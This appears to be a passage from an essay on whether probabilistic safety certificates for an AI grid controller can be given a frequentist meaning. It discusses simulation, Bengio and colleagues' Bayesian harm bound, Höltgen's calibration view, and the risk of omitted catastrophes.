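If the model is too complicated for a direct calculation, the verifier can run it as a simulation. Suppose a computer takes an hour to simulate a year, including the controller's billion commands. Ten thousand computers could then simulate three million years in 12.5 days. If none of those years contained a serious harm, the verifier could use the zero-failure calculation to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly probability of serious harm in the model is below one in a million.

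These runs are real repetitions, since computers carry them out and anyone can count the blackouts. But they repeat a year on the model's simulated grid, not on the country's grid, which the certificate is about.

### What a simulator settles

Several of Hájek's objections disappear inside a simulator. The runs don't require an everlasting Sun. There is also a fact about runs that never take place. A simulator gets its chance events from a random number generator, whose output depends entirely on a starting number, the seed. Whether the run with seed four billion would contain a blackout is therefore settled, even if nobody performs it. The generator has finitely many internal states, so an endless series of runs would eventually repeat itself and the share of harmful years would have a limit. (The series still isn't a collective by Church's standard if it contains both kinds of year, because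 a selection rule could run the same program ahead of time and pick out exactly the harmful ones.)

The controller's peculiarities also cause less trouble. Every run can start with a controller in service, and with its software, its memory and the attackers' knowledge frozen as of 1 March. The certifier can even check whether the old control room would have prevented a blackout, which can't be observed on the real grid, by repeating the run with the same storm and faults but a model of the human operators in charge.

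Other objections now apply to the model itself. One is the reference class problem, because someone has to choose which weather records to use when deciding whether severe ice storms come one year in 25 or one year in 15. The simulation will reproduce whichever figure the programmer entered.

The circularity also moves to the model's input probabilities. The share of harmful runs settles near one in two million because the programmer assigned probabilities to the storms, the line failures and the controller's mistakes. Those probabilities need a meaning before the first run starts. A frequentist can interpret them as limiting frequencies in the real world, but then the certificate gets its meaning from imagined years in the real world, and the simulated years are only used to calculate the number.

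### Three numbers

The definition of guaranteed safe AI allows a set or a distribution of world models instead of a single one. Suppose the certifier has two. In the first, power lines fail separately during storms, and the controller causes a serious harm in one year in 100 million (10⁻⁸). In the second, failures spread from line to line, and the figure is one year in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The certifier gives the first model a weight of 99 per cent and the second 1 per cent. The average is then:

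0.99 × 10⁻⁸ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁶

| Quantity | Value in the example | Repetitions behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency among runs of one model | 10⁻⁸ or 10⁻⁴ | Simulated years that follow that model's rules |
| Average over the models | About 10⁻⁶ | None, unless a computer picks a model at random before each run |
| Frequency in the world | Unknown | Reruns of the real year, if there is a fact about how they would turn out |

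Neither model has a frequency near one in a million. The flawed training runs gave a similar average, but in that case a developer could actually train a thousand controllers and find about one flawed model among them. Here the country has only one grid, on which failures either spread in this way or don't, so the 1 per cent measures how strongly the certifier believes that they do, rather than a share of cases.

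A computer could still produce a frequency of one in a million by choosing a model at random before every simulated year, but that series would mislead the operator after a disaster. A serious harm would raise the weight of the second model from 1 per cent to about 99 per cent, so a similar controller on the same grid would have a risk of about one in 10,000 the following year. In the series, the risk would still be one in a million, because the computer redraws the model every year.

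Ten harmless years would barely change the models' weights, but the ordinary storms in those years could change them a lot. Suppose the first model predicts that two neighbouring lines fail together in one ordinary storm in 100, and the second predicts one in ten. If the country has five such storms a year and no pair of lines fails together in ten years, the second model's weight falls from 1 per cent to about 0.009 per cent, and the average risk falls to about 2 in 100 million. Without the evidence from those fifty storms, the same change would take almost 48,000 harmless years. The storms are informative about large failures because both models connect small failures with large ones.

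This is the best case for model-based certificates, and it depends heavily on which models are on the list. Suppose a third model treats ordinary storms the same way the first does but includes a software fault that causes serious harm in one year out of 10,000. The storms give the certifier no reason to prefer the first model to the third.

### A bound for someone who doesn't know the true model

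Averaging the risks predicted by different models can hide a high risk if the model predicting it has a small weight. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) look for a bound that holds whichever model is correct. They suppose that one of the models is right, though nobody knows which. The highest risk that any model predicts can't be below the true risk, so acting on that figure is safe. To stop one absurd model from ruling out every action, they drop models that the evidence has made implausible enough.

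Each theory gives probabilities for the whole sequence of observations, so it can describe monthly updates and attackers who learn. Let τ* be the true theory, P(τ*) the weight it had before any observations (its prior), and Zₜ all the observations up to time t. The posterior is each theory's weight after Bayes's rule has taken Zₜ into account. Now rank the theories by posterior, and keep a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. If 0 < α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every time t and for every situation and proposed action xₜ:

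P(harm | Zₜ, τ*, xₜ) ≤ the largest P(harm | Zₜ, τᵢ, xₜ) among the theories τᵢ that we keep

The theorem assumes that we can number the theories first, second, third and so on, that the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, and that the true theory generates the observations. It also requires the exact posterior and some technical conditions on how theories assign probabilities to observations.

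The proof uses Ville's inequality. If the true theory generates the observations, the reciprocal of its posterior weight never rises on average, so the chance that the reciprocal ever grows to 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true theory's weight stays at or above δ × P(τ*), which is more than α. In that case we always keep the true theory, so the largest risk among the theories we keep is at least the true risk.

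For the two models of the grid, let the proposed action be running the controller for a year, and let δ be 5 per cent. α must be below 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 to protect against the second model being true. Before any storms, both models are on the list and the bound is 10⁻⁴, a hundred times the certificate's limit, although the average is about one in a million. After the fifty storms, the second model is off the list and the bound falls to 10⁻⁸.

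Another version of the theorem covers independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) data and requires that the theories all differ. Once there is enough data, we only need the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and predicted harm, and its prediction will be at least as high as the true risk. But the theorem doesn't determine how much data is enough, and a grid whose controller changes every month doesn't supply i.i.d. data. Bengio and colleagues themselves call the i.i.d. assumption unrealistic.

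### Which of these probabilities are frequencies?

The first of the three kinds of probability in the bound is the probability of harm under the true theory. A frequentist could read it as the share of harmful years among reruns that start with the same history and the same controller. But the theorem assumes a true theory without explaining what makes it true. So it also assumes the third number in the table, the frequency in the world, rather than deriving it.

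The posterior is the second kind. It measures how plausible each theory is, given the evidence and the starting weights. For a single country, it does not correspond to any frequency.

The third is the confidence, 1 − δ, which the true theory assigns to sequences of observations. If we could restart the country's whole history many times under the true theory, the bound would hold throughout in at least a fraction 1 − δ of those histories. Each repetition is a whole history rather than a year, and the country has only one history. Hájek's regress also returns, because this fraction is itself guaranteed only with probability one.

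The probability that can be certified also depends on the confidence level. Suppose the operator runs the controller only while the bound is at most 0.5 in a million for the year. The guarantee can fail with probability δ, so the overall probability of serious harm under the true theory could be as high as δ plus 0.5 in a million. If δ is 5 per cent, that sum is far above the certified limit of one in a million. To keep the total within the limit, δ must also be at most 0.5 in a million. In the example, ruling out the second model would then take 153 storms without a joint failure, or about 31 years, which is long but much less than three million years.

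In a simulation, all three probabilities can be frequencies. Bengio and colleagues tested their bound on an agent that chose repeatedly among ten actions, up to 25 times per episode. Higher rewards were better, but a reward above a threshold made the simulated device explode and ended the episode. This setup imitates a business in which profit conflicts with safety. The rewards depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones, and the researchers drew a new string for every episode. Each of the 1,024 possible strings was equally likely, so the starting weights were frequencies across episodes. The researchers also knew the true risk of every action.

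In 10,000 episodes where the agent chose at random and explosions didn't end the run, the bound with a larger α was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. (The theorem guarantees nothing once α exceeds 1/1,024.) But most of the cases where the bound held involved fairly safe actions. When an action had an even chance of causing an explosion, the bound with a large α was usually too low, which a regulator who saw only the overall success rate would have missed.

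With small values of α, the agent seldom died, but only because the safety check rejected almost every action. A real list of theories would be much longer than 1,024, so the true theory's prior might be tiny and α would have to be even smaller. The controller might then have to stop running the grid because of some far-fetched theory that the evidence had not yet ruled out.

### Predictions without a true probability

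Perhaps the certifier doesn't need a true frequency. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability is the output of a prediction method. Someone picks a few features of a situation and feeds them into a model, which may be a weather simulation or a table of past frequencies. On this view, different methods give different numbers, and there is no true probability that they are estimating.

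What makes the numbers useful is calibration. Predictions p₁, …, p_d are calibrated on a set of d events if they add up to the number of those events that occur:

p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

Each y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives a 60 per cent chance of rain on each of 100 days and it rains on 60 of them, the forecasts are calibrated on those days. Höltgen shows that if predictions are calibrated within every group of outcomes that matter equally to someone, the total benefit that person expects from a policy equals the total they get.

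On this view, von Mises was too strict about Mr X. When doctors told the actress Angelina Jolie that she had an 87 per cent risk of breast cancer, she could reasonably treat that figure as her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on the doctors' method. Höltgen also thinks the reference class problem "is not actually a problem", because we can choose a method that we expect to be calibrated on the cases we care about.

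That works well for rain. If the grid controller runs for ten years without a serious harm, yearly predictions of one in a million add up to 0.00001, and yearly predictions of one in a thousand add up to 0.01. Both totals are close to the zero harms that occurred, although one risk is a thousand times the other. Höltgen notes that even a single prediction can be approximately calibrated if it is near 0 or 1, but this makes the test too easy to pass for a very rare event.

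A range of probabilities doesn't help much. Höltgen counts ranges as calibrated if the number of events lies between the sum of the lower ends and the sum of the upper ends. Over ten years, the ranges "between zero and one in a million" and "between zero and one in a thousand" therefore pass or fail together, as the two bounds did under finite frequentism.

The certifier could look for a larger set of predictions. Suppose the same verifier gave probabilities for 10,000 possible voltage dips and minor line faults, the probabilities added up to 500, and 490 of the events occurred. Höltgen gives a reason to trust a good record like this. If a method's average error over a whole population of predictions is 0.2, fewer than 0.4 per cent of samples of 500 would show an error below 0.05. But the certificate needs precision of about one in a million. At that precision, the inequality behind the 0.4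 per cent figure would require about six trillion predictions to reduce the share of misleading samples to 5 per cent. Sharper methods that allow for the rarity of the harm need only a few million, which is still far too many.

Adding the blackout prediction to the 10,000 others also does almost nothing to test it, since changing it from one in a million to one in a thousand changes the sum by less than 0.001. Voltage dips also matter much less than a day without power for a million people. Under Höltgen's condition, the operator needs calibration among events of similar gravity, and this controller will produce at most one such event. Including disasters from other machines would enlarge the group, but someone would have to decide which machines belong in it.

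Höltgen concedes that we can't expect calibration when there are only a few predictions about very grave events. Höltgen suggests judging the policy behind a decision instead of the single decision, and taking more care when the stakes are high. That's sensible advice for a regulator with hundreds of systems to approve, but it doesn't help the operator of one grid decide whether to rely on one in a million or one in a thousand. The reference class problem has become the problem of choosing which cases the predictions should be calibrated on, and there are almost no cases of the kind that matters most here.

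### What the model leaves out

If the verifier's figure is 0.5 in a million per year, the certificate is true of the real grid only if everything the model omits adds less than another 0.5 in a million. Omitted events outside the certificate's listed conditions, such as an extreme solar storm, don't count toward that total, but an unforeseen interaction between an update and the companies that trade electricity would. Because the model omits that interaction, even a billion simulated years would contain no blackouts caused by it, however common they were in reality.

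*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible AI catastrophes, including failures of energy grids, into those that people have observed, those they have imagined and those known to "God alone". The total risk is the sum of the three parts, but an analyst can estimate only the first two. Carpenter and colleagues think nobody can anticipate every route to an extreme harm. They warn of what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst thing that has already happened.

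Their remedy is to imagine more catastrophes systematically. One team writes a detailed story of a disaster, and a separate team of insurance underwriters estimates its probability and cost. The teams then repeat this with new stories. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium through Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning. Keeping the writers and underwriters apart should help, because a vivid story can make a remote danger seem likely.

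For the controller, this would add events to the world model that its engineers had not considered. But an underwriter's probability for an event that has never happened is a judgement, with no record to check it against. Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimated losses average out to zero, which is optimistic for disasters that nobody has seen. They admit that analysts who do all this work may become overconfident and underestimate what they have still not imagined. Even a small doubt about what the model omits is enough to exceed the bound. If the certifier thinks there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the model omits a danger that occurs one year in 1,000, this alone adds one in a million to the overall probability.

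An omission also undermines the bound from Bengio and colleagues, because a true theory that isn't on the list has a prior of zero. They illustrate the problem with a fair coin and an observer who considers only two theories, that the coin favours heads and that it favours tails by the same amount. The observer's posterior swings between the two wrong theories forever, coming arbitrarily close to certainty in each. They describe it as an open problem to remove the requirement that one theory on the list be correct about everything.

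The certifier could try to cover omissions with a catch-all theory that agrees with the best model about every ordinary observation but adds a one-in-1,000 chance per year of a serious blackout from some unspecified cause. Only harmless years can count against this theory, because it predicts storms and voltage dips exactly as well as the best model does. While it stays on the list, the bound can't fall below one in 1,000. With δ at 5 per cent and α just low enough to protect against the theory being true, removing it takes about 3,000 harmless years, nearly the same number as in the zero-failure calculation. A catch-all with a yearly chance of one in a million would take three million years to remove. The certifier can lower the bound sooner by leaving such theories out, but then the guarantee doesn't apply if one of them is true.
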